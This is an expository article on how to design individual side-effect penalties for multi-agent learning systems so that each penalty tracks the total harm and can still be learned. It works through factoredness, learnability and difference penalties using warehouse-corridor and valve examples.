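# Can a side-effect penalty for one agent track the total harm and still be learnable?

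## What do factoredness and learnability ask of a side-effect penalty?

A side effect is an unwanted change that an artificial agent causes to its surroundings while doing its task, and that its designers left out of its model of the world. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, give the example of a robot that must push a box from one place to another as fast as possible. Its model covers everything that affects speed but omits a rug on the way, so the robot pushes the box across the rug and dirties it. One remedy is a side-effect penalty, a number that grows with the damage and that the designer subtracts from the robot's task reward. Saisubramanian and colleagues review earlier work that bases this number on the distance between the current state of the world and a baseline state, or on the change in the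 agent's ability to pursue other goals. They also let the penalty vary with the user's tolerance, since someone who would otherwise wait ten times longer for the box may prefer a little dirt.

That work mostly concerns one agent, but several agents together can cause damage that none of them causes alone. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes warehouse robots that carry large shelves. Each robot's model is adequate for its own job, and each robot by itself does little or no harm. But when several of them take their shelves through a narrow corridor at once, people can no longer use it. Testing the robots one by one would never reveal the problem, because the harm depends on the joint action, which is the list of what every agent does at the same moment. Here z denotes a joint action, and H(z) denotes the total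 harm, which is the side-effect damage that all the agents together do when their joint action is z.

A single learner controlling all the robots could try to minimise H directly, but it would have to search a very large set of joint actions. Ten robots with two choices each have 1,024 joint actions, and a hundred robots have about 10^30. In many systems the agents also cannot exchange enough information for central control. So designers usually let each agent learn for itself, which requires a per-agent penalty p_i that agent i learns to keep low. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also arrive at individual penalties, but in planning. In their setting a robot's movements and task reward depend only on its own state and actions, so each robot could plan alone if there were no penalty on the joint action. Replacing that penalty with individual ones lets the robots plan separately again.

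All of this assumes that someone can score the total harm, H. Rustagi and Saisubramanian use a central monitor for this, with a model of the side effects that comes from either the designers or human feedback. The two criteria below concern only how to get from H to the penalty p_i.

### Ten robots and a corridor

We can work through the definitions by hand in a small version of the warehouse. Ten robots each have a delivery to make, and each either goes through a corridor that people also use or takes a longer detour. Let k be the number that go through the corridor. How the harm grows with k depends on the corridor, and three cases behave quite differently.

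| Robots in the corridor (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive harm, 2k | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Saturating harm, 10 ln(1+k) | 0 | 6.9 | 11.0 | 13.9 | 17.9 | 24.0 |
| Threshold harm, 0 up to k = 2 and 30 from k = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Additive harm fits a corridor where each passing robot makes somebody wait the same short time. With saturating harm, the first robot causes most of the harm, perhaps because people stop using the corridor once they meet a robot in it, and the tenth adds less than 1. Threshold harm is closest to the case Rustagi and Saisubramanian have in mind, where people can squeeze past two robots but not three.

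### Factoredness

Both criteria come from work that David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer did at NASA's Ames Research Center between 1999 and 2004, which was not about side effects. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) is about large systems of learning agents with little or no central control, such as routers in a communication network, constellations of satellites or groups of planetary exploration vehicles. The designer of such a system has a "world utility" G that rates the whole system's performance, and must choose a "private utility" g_i for each agent to pursue. Wolpert and Tumer wanted to know which private utilities lead to a high world utility when competent learners pursue them.

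Their answer begins with a condition on signs. Take any joint action z, and change the action of agent i alone to get z′. The signal is factored if, for every agent and every such change,

sign[ g_i(z) − g_i(z′) ] = sign[ G(z) − G(z′) ].

The original version compares whole histories of a system, including the later effects of the change. For a single choice like the corridor, it reduces to this line.

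Wolpert and Tumer wrote it for rewards, which agents try to raise, whereas agents try to lower a penalty and designers want less harm. The translation costs nothing. Set G equal to −H and g_i equal to −p_i, and both sides of the equation flip together:

sign[ p_i(z) − p_i(z′) ] = sign[ H(z) − H(z′) ].

A penalty p_i is factored if, whenever agent i alone changes its action, p_i moves in the same direction as total harm and stays the same when total harm does. The original programme has a precedent for minimizing a world utility instead of maximizing it. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert used the error of a set of faulty measuring devices as the world utility, and the agents had to make it as small as possible.

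Factoredness considers only changes by one agent at a time, and Wolpert and Tumer use road traffic to explain why. Suppose each driver's utility is the speed of that driver's own journey, and the world utility is the sum of these. Then any change that leaves every driver at least as well off also leaves the world utility at least as high, a property they call weak triviality. Rush-hour roads have this property and still jam, because each driver decides alone, given what the others do, and a driver who saves a minute by pushing onto a full road may add far more than that to everyone else's journeys. Similarly, individual penalties that sum to the total harm are always weakly trivial, but that does not make them factored.

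Factoredness guarantees that if the agents settle into a Nash equilibrium, where each agent's action is best for its own signal given the actions of the others, no agent can improve the world utility by changing its action alone. Tumer and Wolpert note that two agents who changed their actions together might still do better. Wolpert and Tumer also note that an agent can improve its own signal while doing any amount of damage to the signals of others, so long as the world utility does not suffer. For example, a robot can lower both its own penalty and the total harm while raising its neighbour's penalty.

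In Wolpert and Tumer's systems, an agent pursues only its private utility, so only the order in which that utility ranks the agent's options matters. A side-effect penalty is usually used alongside a task reward, so its size matters too. Suppose the harm is saturating and every robot that uses the corridor gets a flat penalty of 2. This penalty is factored, since one more robot always means more harm. But a robot that would be alone in the corridor adds 6.9 to the harm and gets a penalty of only 2. If taking the detour would lose it 3 in task reward, it will use the corridor, although the harm it adds outweighs the reward it saves. An exactly matched penalty, which changes by the same amount as H whenever agent i alone changes its action, would make this robot take the detour. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's robots put the task strictly first, up to an allowed slack, and use the penalty only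 to choose among the remaining options. In a single choice of that kind, only the ranking matters.

Factoredness, as Wolpert and Tumer defined it, either holds or fails, so a signal that violates it in even one case in a million is not factored. Adrian Agogino and Tumer later introduced the degree of factoredness, which is a percentage. It is the share of changes to one agent's action, taken across all joint actions, that move the agent's signal and the system-wide quantity in the same direction.

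The flat charge of 2 is an own-action penalty, meaning it depends only on what the robot itself does. With additive or saturating harm, its degree of factoredness is 100%. With threshold harm, a robot that switches from the detour to the corridor still raises its penalty by 2, but the total harm changes only if exactly two of the other nine robots are already going through. That is true for 36 of the 512 combinations of choices the nine can make. The penalty and the harm therefore change together in 7% of cases, and only the penalty changes in the other 93%.

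Agogino and Tumer's formula for factoredness applies a step function to the product of the two changes, which is zero whenever either quantity stays the same. If a zero product counts as agreement, the flat charge gets a perfect score on threshold harm. If it counts as disagreement, H itself, used as a penalty, gets only 7%. Neither result makes sense. Counting a zero change as agreeing only with another zero change avoids both, and it is the rule that fits Wolpert and Tumer's sign condition. The choice hardly matters for rewards that vary smoothly, but side effects often have thresholds.

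### Learnability

A factored penalty can still be useless to the agent that learns from it. Learning by trial and error means taking an action, watching the signal, and crediting the action with whatever happened. If the signal depends mostly on what others did, the credit goes astray. Wolpert and Tumer therefore compare two sensitivities. Redraw agent i's action at random while the others keep theirs, and record the average size of the change in the signal. Then keep agent i's action, redraw everybody else's, and record the average size of the change again. Learnability is the ratio:

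learnability of p_i = (average change in p_i when agent i's action varies) ÷ (average change in p_i when the others' actions vary).

They call the top of the fraction the signal and the bottom the noise. Agogino and Tumer use a ratio of the same form. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer inverted the comparison and called it opacity, which measures how far the actions of others drown out the agent's own. Low opacity therefore means high learnability. These ratios apply to penalties unchanged because they contain only the sizes of changes, not their signs.

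Multiplying a signal by a constant scales both parts of the fraction equally, and adding a constant changes neither, so neither operation affects learnability. If robots fail to respond to a penalty, making it ten times heavier can change the balance between penalty and task, but it doesn't help a robot find out which of its actions raised the penalty, because the noise also grows tenfold.

The learnability ratio is infinite when the other agents' actions make no difference to an agent's signal, and Wolpert and Tumer show that this happens only if the signal is a function of the agent's own state alone. The flat corridor charge meets this condition. A robot can learn it fully from one trip each way, but under threshold harm the robot learns the wrong thing 93% of the time. In *A Survey of Collectives*, Tumer and Wolpert compare a well-designed system to a well-run company in which employees'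 pay is both factored and learnable. Stock options make pay factored by tying it to the firm's performance. They work better in small companies than in large ones, where few employees can see how their actions move the share price. The survey adds that, in general, a system cannot be both factored and perfectly learnable for all its agents at once.

### Why the team penalty is hard to learn from

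The obvious way to get a factored penalty is to penalize every agent by the whole of H. This team penalty is factored by definition, and it is exactly matched because p_i and H are the same number. The reward version, in which every agent receives the full world utility, was the usual practice in multi-agent learning when Wolpert and Tumer wrote. But such a signal can be hard to learn from in a large system, where, Wolpert and Tumer write, the effects of an agent's actions on it may be "swamped" by everything else that goes into it.

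We can calculate how noisy the team penalty is in the corridor example. Suppose the harm is additive, there are 100 robots, and each of the 99 other than robot i goes through with probability one half. The number of those 99 in the corridor then has a standard deviation of just under 5. Each adds 2 to the harm, so their choices alone give the team penalty a standard deviation of about 10, while robot i's own choice changes it by 2.

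Suppose robot i makes n trips through the corridor and n detours, then compares the average penalty of the two. The standard error of the difference is 10 × √(2/n). For the true difference of 2 to equal two standard errors, n must be about 200. With ten robots, the other nine produce a standard deviation of 3, so 18 trials of each action are enough. With N robots, robot i needs 2(N − 1) trials of each action. The harm of 2 that each robot adds cancels out of this formula because rescaling the penalty changes the difference and the noise by the same factor.

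Tumer and Wolpert later gave a definition of learnability that is close to this calculation. It divides the difference between the average signals of two actions by the typical spread of the signal when the action is held fixed. By this definition, the team penalty has a learnability of about 0.67 with ten robots and 0.2 with a hundred. The number of trials needed per action is 8 divided by the square of the learnability, so a penalty with half the learnability takes four times as many trials to learn from.

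The growth in proportion to the number of agents also occurs outside the corridor example. In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnell and Ng (2005) proved that, in the worst case, cooperative agents that learn from a global reward alone need a number of real-world examples that grows at least roughly linearly with the number of agents. The corridor arithmetic covers one simple comparison of averages, but this bound covers every algorithm that relies on the global signal, so a better algorithm of that kind would not avoid it in the worst case. Bagnell and Ng also describe a class of algorithms that use local reward signals, and show that the number of samples these need grows only logarithmically with the number of agents.

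Tumer and Wolpert saw the effect in simulation. In their test, 100 agents each decided whether one noisy measuring device should join a set, and the aim was to bring the average distortion of the chosen devices as close to zero as possible. Each run lasted 200 steps. The agents chose at random for the first 20, then began learning a few at a time, and the results are averages over 1,000 runs. Agents that learned from the common error did worse than a greedy search, which tried new sets and kept the improvements. Having more devices to choose from should make a better set possible, but as the number of devices grew, these agents' results improved only about as fast as those of random choice. This is one stylised problem with a deliberately crude learning rule, but like the corridor, it has many agents with two options each and one shared number to reduce.

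Assuming that the other 99 robots choose randomly and independently makes learning easier in one respect, because their contributions tend to average out. If the robots tend to move together, say because they all serve the same rush of orders, this no longer happens. In the extreme case where a single coin toss decides whether they all go through or all stay away, the standard deviation is 99 and robot i needs about 19,600 trials of each action.

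Learnability also depends on the shape of the harm. Saturating harm is no harder to learn from than additive harm, because robot i's effect and the noise both shrink as the corridor fills. Robot i needs about 19 trials with ten robots and 200 with a hundred. Threshold harm is harder to learn from. With ten robots, robot i's choice changes the harm in only 7% of cases, though by 30 when it does, and it takes about 82 trials of each action to see the average effect. With a hundred robots choosing at random, robot i's choice matters only if exactly two of the other 99 are in the corridor, which has a chance of about one in 10^26. Its penalty is therefore almost always 30 whatever it does, and it can't learn anything from the penalty until most of the others have started avoiding the corridor.

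Wolpert and Tumer distinguish two kinds of noise. The first interferes with learning, because other agents' actions obscure the effect of an agent's own action. The second remains after learning is over. If the best action depends on what others are about to do, an agent that cannot see them will often choose badly however well it has learned. Additive harm in the corridor involves only the first kind, because a robot that goes through adds 2 to the harm whoever else is there, while threshold harm involves both. Wolpert and Tumer point out that giving the agent more information is one way to reduce either kind. A robot that can count the others in the corridor before it chooses has no noise left to average away, even under the team penalty, because it can compare the results of its actions when the same number of others are present.

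When such a count can't be obtained, the designer has to remove the noise from the penalty itself. The companion paper *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, by Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, does this by subtracting from the world utility the value it would have had if the agent's action were fixed at some preset choice. Applied to harm, this subtraction gives the difference penalty.

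## When can one penalty have both properties in full?

The difference penalty removes part of the noise that other agents add to a signal. Removing all of it would require a penalty with zero opacity, which a factored system cannot in general give to every agent. Wolpert and Tumer state this limit in their 2001 paper on payoff functions. Tumer and Wolpert explain that the two aims tend to conflict because a signal that keeps an agent from working against the others has to depend on what the others do, which makes it complicated and hard to optimise.

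Wolpert and Tumer gave the argument for this result in 1999. Two agents each choose a number, positive or negative, and the world utility is the product of the two. If the first agent has chosen 3, the second raises the world utility from 3 to 6 by moving from 1 to 2. If the first has chosen −3, the same move lowers it from −3 to −6. A perfectly learnable signal for the second agent depends only on its own number, so the move changes the signal in the same way in both cases, and the change must be wrong in one. Wolpert and Tumer call the system "anti-factored" when the signal changes in the opposite direction from the world utility.

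One example proves that the two properties can conflict, but they don't always. With additive harm in the corridor, the flat charge of 2 is factored and has zero opacity. The result doesn't settle which kinds of harm allow both properties, as in the corridor, and which don't, as with the product.

### The ranking condition

Write H(a, w) for the total harm when agent i takes action a and the joint action of all the others is w. Wolpert and Tumer proved a theorem that lists every factored signal there is. In terms of penalties, p_i is factored exactly when

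p_i = Φ_i(w, H),

where Φ_i is any function that increases with H as long as w stays the same. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, proved a more general version that makes no assumption about what kind of variables the actions are. The designer may stretch or squeeze the harm at will, and may do so differently for each thing the others might do, so long as more harm always means more penalty.

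An own-action penalty is the special case in which the stretching cancels w completely. For example, with saturating harm, a robot with three others in the corridor can make the harm 13.9 by staying out or 16.1 by going in. With nine others, the values are 23.0 and 24.0. In both cases, the flat penalty maps the lower value to 0 and the higher one to 2.

We can now prove that agent i has a factored own-action penalty if and only if the ranking of its actions by harm is the same whatever the other agents do. The proof uses Wolpert and Tumer's definitions but does not come from their papers.

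Suppose first that such a penalty exists, and call it ψ(a). For any two actions a and b, factoredness requires

sign[ ψ(a) − ψ(b) ] = sign[ H(a, w) − H(b, w) ] for every w.

The left side doesn't contain w, so the right side can't change with w. For the other direction, suppose the ranking never changes. Let w₀ be any joint action of the others, and let ψ(a) = H(a, w₀). This ψ ranks the agent's actions correctly against w₀, and therefore against every other w. The designer can therefore find the penalty by fixing the others' actions, trying each of the agent's actions, and setting its penalty to the harm that results.

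When each agent has two options and the harm depends only on how many choose the first, as in the corridor, the condition is that the harm rises with every additional robot, falls with every additional robot, or never changes. Additive and saturating harm meet this condition. Threshold harm does not, because most additional robots don't change the harm, but the flat charge still never favours the more harmful action in that case.

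A worse failure occurs when the ranking flips. Suppose a tank has an inlet valve and an outlet valve, each controlled by a different agent. The water level stays constant when both valves are closed, and also when both are open, because water then flows out as fast as it flows in. If only one is open, the tank overflows or runs dry, and the harm is 10.

| | Outlet closed | Outlet open |
|---|---|---|
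| **Inlet closed** | 0 | 10 |
| **Inlet open** | 10 | 0 |

Opening the inlet adds 10 to the harm if the outlet is closed and removes 10 if it is open. A charge for opening the inlet is therefore right only when the outlet is closed, and a charge for closing it is right only when the outlet is open. A penalty that is the same for both actions is always wrong, because the harm changes and the penalty doesn't. When the outlet is equally likely to be open or closed, no own-action penalty has a degree of factoredness above 50%. The harm here is Wolpert and Tumer's product in a different form. If an open valve counts as +1 and a closed one as −1, the harm is 5 minus 5 times the product of the two.

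Harms of this kind come from failed coordination. Two robots carrying a cabinet do damage if one lets go, and two robots that meet head-on in a passage collide if one steps to its left and the other to its right. Neither letting go nor stepping left is harmful in itself, so there is no single action to attach a fixed penalty to.

The condition applies to each agent separately, which is why the impossibility result is stated in terms of "every" agent. Suppose robot A carries paint through a lobby in either an open or a closed can, and robot B either lays a floor sheet or doesn't. The sheet is a nuisance with a harm of 1, and a closed can adds no harm. With an open can, the total harm is 3 without the sheet and 2 with it. The open can is always worse than the closed one, by 3 without the sheet and by 1 with it, so A can have a penalty with both properties. B can't, because laying the sheet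 adds 1 to the harm if A's can is closed but reduces it by 1 if the can is open.

If B could see the can before deciding, one penalty could have both properties in full. A penalty for laying the sheet under a closed can, and for leaving the floor bare under an open one, is factored, and it has no noise for B because B knows whether the can is open. More generally, the ranking of an agent's actions needs to stay the same only across those actions of the others that the agent can't tell apart. This doesn't help two valve agents that must act at the same moment.

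Where no such information is available, Wolpert and Tumer advise designers to settle for high factoredness and high learnability. They add that the emphasis should shift towards factoredness as the agents approach a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise the system may converge to the wrong point. This fits a training schedule that starts with a crude penalty the agents can learn quickly and later replaces it with one that tracks the total harm more closely.

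### Adding the task reward

Everything so far depends only on the order of an agent's options. Wolpert and Tumer's theory deliberately works this way. They measure an agent's performance by its "intelligence", the fraction of its alternatives that would have done no better, so any two signals that rank the alternatives alike give the same score. Wolpert's list of factored signals includes a difference between two utilities multiplied by any positive factor, which may even vary with what the other agents do. Tumer and Wolpert likewise say that a more learnable signal gives better expected results if the designer scales it appropriately.

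The designer of a side-effect penalty doesn't have this freedom, because the agent subtracts the penalty from a task reward. Let R_i(a) be agent i's task reward, which depends only on its own action, as it does for Rustagi and Saisubramanian's robots. Suppose the designer wants the sum of all task rewards minus the total harm to be as large as possible. When agent i switches from b to a while the others do w, the two gains are

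designer's gain = [ R_i(a) − R_i(b) ] − [ H(a, w) − H(b, w) ]

agent's gain = [ R_i(a) − R_i(b) ] − [ p_i(a, w) − p_i(b, w) ].

If p_i is exactly matched, the second brackets are equal and the agent gains exactly when the designer does. If the brackets differ, some task reward will make one gain while the other loses. For example, when the lone robot adds 6.9 to the harm and faces a flat charge of 2, any gain in task reward between 2 and 6.9 leaves the robot better off and the designer worse off. So a penalty agrees with the designer for every possible task reward if and only if it is exactly matched. This argument and the next are again not Wolpert and Tumer's, whose agents have no separate task reward.

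The same two lines also show how much the designer can lose from a mismatch. The agent makes a wrong choice only when the difference in task reward lies between the change in penalty and the change in harm, so the designer's loss from that choice is at most the gap between the two changes. If the changes never differ by more than 0.5, the designer loses at most 0.5 per decision, whatever the task.

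Exact matching also fixes the form of the penalty. If p_i and H always change by the same amount when agent i alone changes its action, the difference between them can depend only on the others, so

p_i = H + f_i(w).

The designer can still choose the offset f_i. Setting it to zero gives the team penalty, and setting it to minus the harm under agent i's default action gives the difference penalty. In game theory, a game in which every player's payoff tracks a common quantity in this way is called an exact potential game. Wolpert and Tumer use that name for the simplest case, in which every agent receives the whole world utility.

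For an exactly matched penalty to be an own-action penalty too, the offset must cancel everything in H that depends on the others. This is possible for all agents at once only if the harm is additive, meaning that it is a constant plus a separate contribution from each agent:

H(z) = c + ψ₁(z₁) + ψ₂(z₂) + … + ψ_N(z_N).

We can prove this by starting from any joint action and switching the agents one at a time to the actions z prescribes. If every agent has an exactly matched own-action penalty ψ_i, each switch changes the harm by the change in that agent's ψ_i, no matter which agents have already switched. Adding up these changes gives the formula. Conversely, if the formula holds, each ψ_i is an exactly matched own-action penalty.

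Additivity is much stronger than the ranking condition, as the corridor example with saturating harm shows. The table gives the harm that one robot prevents by taking the detour when k robots, including itself, would otherwise use the corridor.

| Robots in the corridor (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm saved if one leaves | 6.93 | 4.05 | 2.88 | 2.23 | 1.82 | 1.54 | 1.18 | 0.95 |

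If the detour lowers a robot's task reward by 2, it is worth taking at k = 4, where it saves 2.23, but not at k = 5, where it saves 1.82. With a fixed charge above 2, the robot takes the detour in both cases, and with a charge below 2, it takes the corridor in both. So no fixed charge is right for both cases, even though every positive one is factored.

The loss from a fixed charge depends on the tasks. If no robot's detour costs between 0.95 and 6.93, any fixed charge in that range always gives the right decision. If detours can cost any amount, the midpoint, 3.94, has the smallest worst-case loss. The designer then loses at most 2.99 on a single decision.

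However, whether each of these decisions is right depends on what the other robots do, and a fixed charge can sometimes lead to a better joint result than an exactly matched penalty. Suppose each of the ten robots can take a detour that lowers its task reward by 2. If they all take it, they lose 20 in task reward and cause no harm. If they all go through the corridor, the harm is 24.0. Any fixed charge above 2 makes them all take the detour, which is the better outcome. Under an exactly matched penalty, ten robots that are already using the corridor will stay there, since each would give up 2 in task reward to reduce its penalty by 0.95. This is a Nash equilibrium, and matching guarantees nothing more than that.

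The fixed charge works well here because all the robots face the same detour. If the detour instead costs one robot 5 and each of the others 0.5, and the charge is 3, nine robots take the detour and the tenth goes through the corridor, adding 6.9 to the harm to save itself 5. With an exactly matched penalty, the nine still leave the corridor, and the tenth then leaves too.

### Weighted sums and priority orders

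Subtracting a penalty from a task reward gives a weighted sum, so enough task reward can outweigh any amount of harm. The alternative is a strict priority order. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's robots use one that puts the task first, up to an allowed slack.

There the right ranking is enough for a single choice, because the robot's own task fixes which options are allowed, and a factored penalty ranks the same one as least harmful as H does. In the saturating corridor, if the slack is 3 and the detour uses 2 of it, a robot takes the detour whether the penalty is 0.1 or 100. So the designer can use a penalty that each robot learns from one trip each way, without knowing how much harm each robot adds.

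To get both properties this way, the designer has to give up comparing task reward with harm. The tenth robot in the corridor gives up 2 in task reward to prevent 0.95 in harm, while a robot that would lose 3.1 in task reward by taking the detour goes through even when it is alone and adds 6.9 in harm. Tightening or loosening the slack only changes where these mistakes occur. The priority order is therefore the wrong goal for a designer who has a rate of exchange between task reward and harm in mind, even if it makes the penalty easy to learn.

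A designer can also put harm first and let the task decide only between equally harmful options. It is then very important that the penalty stays the same whenever the harm does. Under threshold harm, a robot that would be alone in the corridor does no harm by using it, so the task should decide whether it goes through. Even a small flat penalty for using the corridor would override the task and send the robot on the detour every time.

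Even with a priority order, a penalty must do more than rank outcomes correctly if the agent has to choose before it knows what the others will do. For example, a robot might have to leave a crate in one of two places. In the first, the crate always does a harm of 4. In the second, it does a harm of 9 if another robot comes past, which has a probability of one half, and none otherwise. The average harm is 4 in the first place and 4.5 in the second. If the penalty is the square root of the harm, it is factored, because it rises and falls with H. But it averages 2 in the first place and 1.5 in the second, so the robot picks the second, even though that does more harm on average.

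Penalties that keep the order of harms but distort their sizes can cause this mistake. An exactly matched penalty can't, because its offset shifts the average for both places by the same amount. A factored own-action penalty can't either, because it exists only where the less harmful action is less harmful in every case, and therefore also on average.

The nearest experimental work on several objectives at once is *Analysing the Effects of Reward Shaping in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, by Mannion, Duggan and Howley. It studies rewards rather than side effects, but a task and a harm are also two objectives. They gave each agent a difference reward, the reward counterpart of the difference penalty, computed separately for each objective. They proved that this doesn't change the ranking of an agent's actions on any objective. The proof subtracts the same quantity, which doesn't depend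 on the agent's own action, from both sides of an inequality.

As stated, their theorem covers only how options are ranked, which is enough for a priority order. The proof also shows that the size of every difference is preserved, because the same quantity is subtracted from both sides. A weighted sum of the separate difference rewards therefore ranks an agent's options exactly as the same weighted sum of the system-wide scores does.

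Mannion and colleagues tested difference rewards on a problem in which each agent is a tourist on a beach with five sections, who can stay put or move one section along. There are two system-wide scores. One is highest when the number of tourists in a section matches its capacity, and the other when two types of tourist are present in equal numbers. The scores conflict, so the best outcomes form a Pareto-optimal set, in which neither score can rise unless the other falls. The problem is small enough to enumerate, so they knew in advance that this set had 12 outcomes with 50 tourists and 19 with 100.

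The agents learned from an equally weighted sum of the two scores over 10,000 one-step episodes, and Mannion and colleagues repeated each experiment 50 times. Agents with difference rewards found all 12 outcomes in the smaller problem and 16 of the 19 in the larger. Agents that all received the system-wide scores found none in either problem, and neither did agents that each received only the score of their own section. These totals count every outcome that any of the 50 runs reached, so they measure how well the agents searched rather than where they settled. Still, the system-wide scores, which are factored on both objectives, did little better than random choice in the smaller problem. They averaged 1.43 on a standard measure of how much of the possible trade-off a set of outcomes covers, compared with 1.38 for random choice, 1.97 for difference rewards and a maximum of 1.98.

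Exact matching is easily lost when scores are rescaled. Before adding the two scores, Mannion and colleagues divided each one by its range, but the ranges of the difference rewards were not in the same proportion as those of the system-wide scores. From the ranges they list, one point of the second score (the mix of types) counted as much as 9.6 points of the first (capacity) for agents with the system-wide signal, but only 6.3 points for agents with difference rewards. With 100 tourists, the figures were 16.0 and 7.1. The two groups were therefore pursuing different compromises, which may explain some of the gap between their results. This matters little in a search for many different compromises, but a designer who has already decided how much task reward a unit of harm is worth would have to divide the harm and the penalty by the same number.

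Mannion and colleagues also point out that a weighted sum may not reach every Pareto-optimal outcome, whatever the weights. They suggest trying a thresholded priority order, in which an objective stops counting once it is good enough and the next one takes priority, but all their own agents learned from weighted sums.

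## How much does subtracting a counterfactual help?

Every exactly matched penalty has the form H + f_i(w), so the designer's only remaining choice is the offset f_i. The difference penalty uses the offset to cancel as much as possible of what the other agents do. The designer first picks a default action d for agent i, such as taking the detour. After each joint action, the designer works out what the total harm would have been if agent i had taken d and all the others had acted exactly as they did. The penalty is the harm that occurred minus this counterfactual harm:

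D_i(a, w) = H(a, w) − H(d, w).

Suppose harm in the corridor is saturating and robot i is one of six that go through. The total harm is 19.46. If robot i had taken the detour, five robots would have gone through and the harm would have been 17.92, so robot i's penalty is the difference, 1.54. A robot that takes the detour has a penalty of 0, because its action is its default.

To prove that the penalty is exactly matched, compare two actions a and b while the others do w:

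D_i(a, w) − D_i(b, w) = [H(a, w) − H(d, w)] − [H(b, w) − H(d, w)] = H(a, w) − H(b, w).

The default term appears in both penalties, so it cancels in their difference, whatever d is. If the default is the corridor instead of the detour, robot i gets 0 for going through and −1.54 for staying out, but the gap is still 1.54.

Lawson and Wolpert's *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* makes the same argument with a derivative. Each agent sets one control voltage on a simulated circuit, and together the agents try to minimize the circuit's error. An agent's signal is the error minus what the error would be if its own voltage were zero. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's voltage, so the signal and the error have the same slope with respect to that voltage.

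The default doesn't have to be something the agent could do. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* calls the substitution "fictional" because the resulting state need not obey the system's dynamics. The designer only needs to be able to score the harm in that state. The default may vary with what the other agents do, but it must not depend on the agent's own action, or the two default terms in the proof would no longer cancel.

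Because all exactly matched penalties change by the same amounts, they have the same Nash equilibria, including the one in which all ten robots stay in the corridor even though they would do better to leave together. The subtraction and the choice of default can therefore affect only how quickly the agents learn.

### What the subtraction removes

When harm is additive, the difference penalty removes all the noise. With the detour as the default, a robot's penalty is 2 if it goes through and 0 if it doesn't, whatever the other robots do. This is the same as the flat charge from the additive corridor, but the designer doesn't have to know that the harm is additive. The difference penalty also works when a single coin toss moves all the other robots together, a case in which the team penalty needs about 19,600 trials of each action.

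When harm is saturating, a little noise remains in the difference penalty. Suppose 100 robots choose at random, so that about 50 use the corridor, give or take 5. One more robot adds about 0.2 to the harm. The choices of the others give the team penalty a standard deviation of about 1, five times the effect of one robot's own choice. For a robot that goes through, the difference penalty has a standard deviation of only about 0.02, because five robots more or fewer hardly change how much harm one additional robot adds.

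The table repeats the earlier calculation of how many times a robot must try each action before the true average difference equals two standard errors. The other robots choose at random, and the default action is the detour.

| Harm | Robots | Average effect of going through | Trials, team penalty | Trials, difference penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 10 | 2 | 18 | 1 |
| Additive | 100 | 2 | 198 | 1 |
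| Saturating | 10 | 1.8 | 19 | 1 |
| Saturating | 100 | 0.2 | about 200 | 1 |
| Threshold | 10 | 2.1 | 82 | 53 |

With threshold harm and ten robots, the subtraction reduces the number of trials needed by only about a third. The difference penalty is 30 if exactly two others are in the corridor and 0 otherwise, so a robot that goes through gets a penalty in only 7% of cases. The subtraction removes variation in the harm that the others would have caused anyway, but most of the noise under threshold harm comes from variation in the robot's own effect, which the subtraction can't remove.

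The results for saturating harm also depend on the other robots choosing independently. If one coin toss decides whether the other 99 robots all go through or all stay away, robot i's effect is either 6.9 or 0.1. Robot i then needs about 4 trials of each action with the difference penalty, compared with about 300 with the team penalty.

Subtracting a counterfactual can even add noise. Suppose that in the tank with two valves, the harm is 10 if exactly one valve is open and 0 otherwise, and the outlet is closed 80% of the time. Under the team penalty, the agent at the inlet gets an average penalty of 8 for opening its valve and 2 for closing it, with a standard deviation of 4 in both cases. With "closed" as the default, its difference penalty for opening is +10 when the outlet is closed and −10 when the outlet is open, and its penalty for closing is always 0. The average gap between the two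 actions is still 6, but the standard deviation for opening rises to 8, so the agent needs about seven trials of each action to tell them apart instead of about four. The counterfactual harm here is high exactly when the actual harm is low, so subtracting it increases the variation.

In a large system where each agent affects only a small part of the harm, subtracting a counterfactual is unlikely to make the penalty harder to learn, because most of the harm is the same with and without the agent. Wolpert splits the world utility into a part that the agent can influence and a part that only the other agents can influence. He proves a lower bound on how much the subtraction improves learnability, and this bound becomes very large when the second part varies much more than the first.

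### Which counterfactual to subtract

Wolpert and Tumer call the difference signal with a fixed default the wonderful life utility, after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. The name fits best when the default represents the agent's absence. Wolpert notes that in such cases the utility can be seen as an extension of the Groves mechanism, a scheme from economics that, roughly, pays each participant according to its effect on everyone's total.

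The main alternative is the aristocrat utility. It subtracts an average over all the actions the agent could have taken, each with a weight f(a), where the weights sum to 1. As a penalty it is

A_i(a, w) = H(a, w) − Σ_b f(b) H(b, w).

The name loosely refers to comparing the agent's actual action with the average one. The average depends only on the others' actions, so the proof of exact matching still holds. With equal weights, a robot in the corridor with five others gets a penalty of 0.77 for going through and −0.77 for taking the detour.

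Tumer and Wolpert give the aristocrat utility as the most learnable of all difference utilities, under what they call benign approximations. The reason is fairly simple. All exactly matched penalties have the same average gap between two actions, so the designer can improve learnability only by reducing the noise. Suppose the designer subtracts some function S(w). Averaged over the agent's actions with weights f, the variance that remains is

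Σ_a f(a) · Var[ H(a, w) − S(w) ],

where the variance is over what the others do. Measure the harm of each action from its own average, which shifts S only by a constant. For each w, the sum then contains the weighted average squared distance between S(w) and the harms of the agent's possible actions. The number with the smallest average squared distance from a set of numbers is their mean, so the best S(w) is the weighted average of the harms. A constant S gives the team penalty, so an aristocrat penalty with these weights can't be noisier than the team penalty either. For the inlet valve with equal weights, the average harm is always 5, and the aristocrat penalty is the team penalty minus 5.

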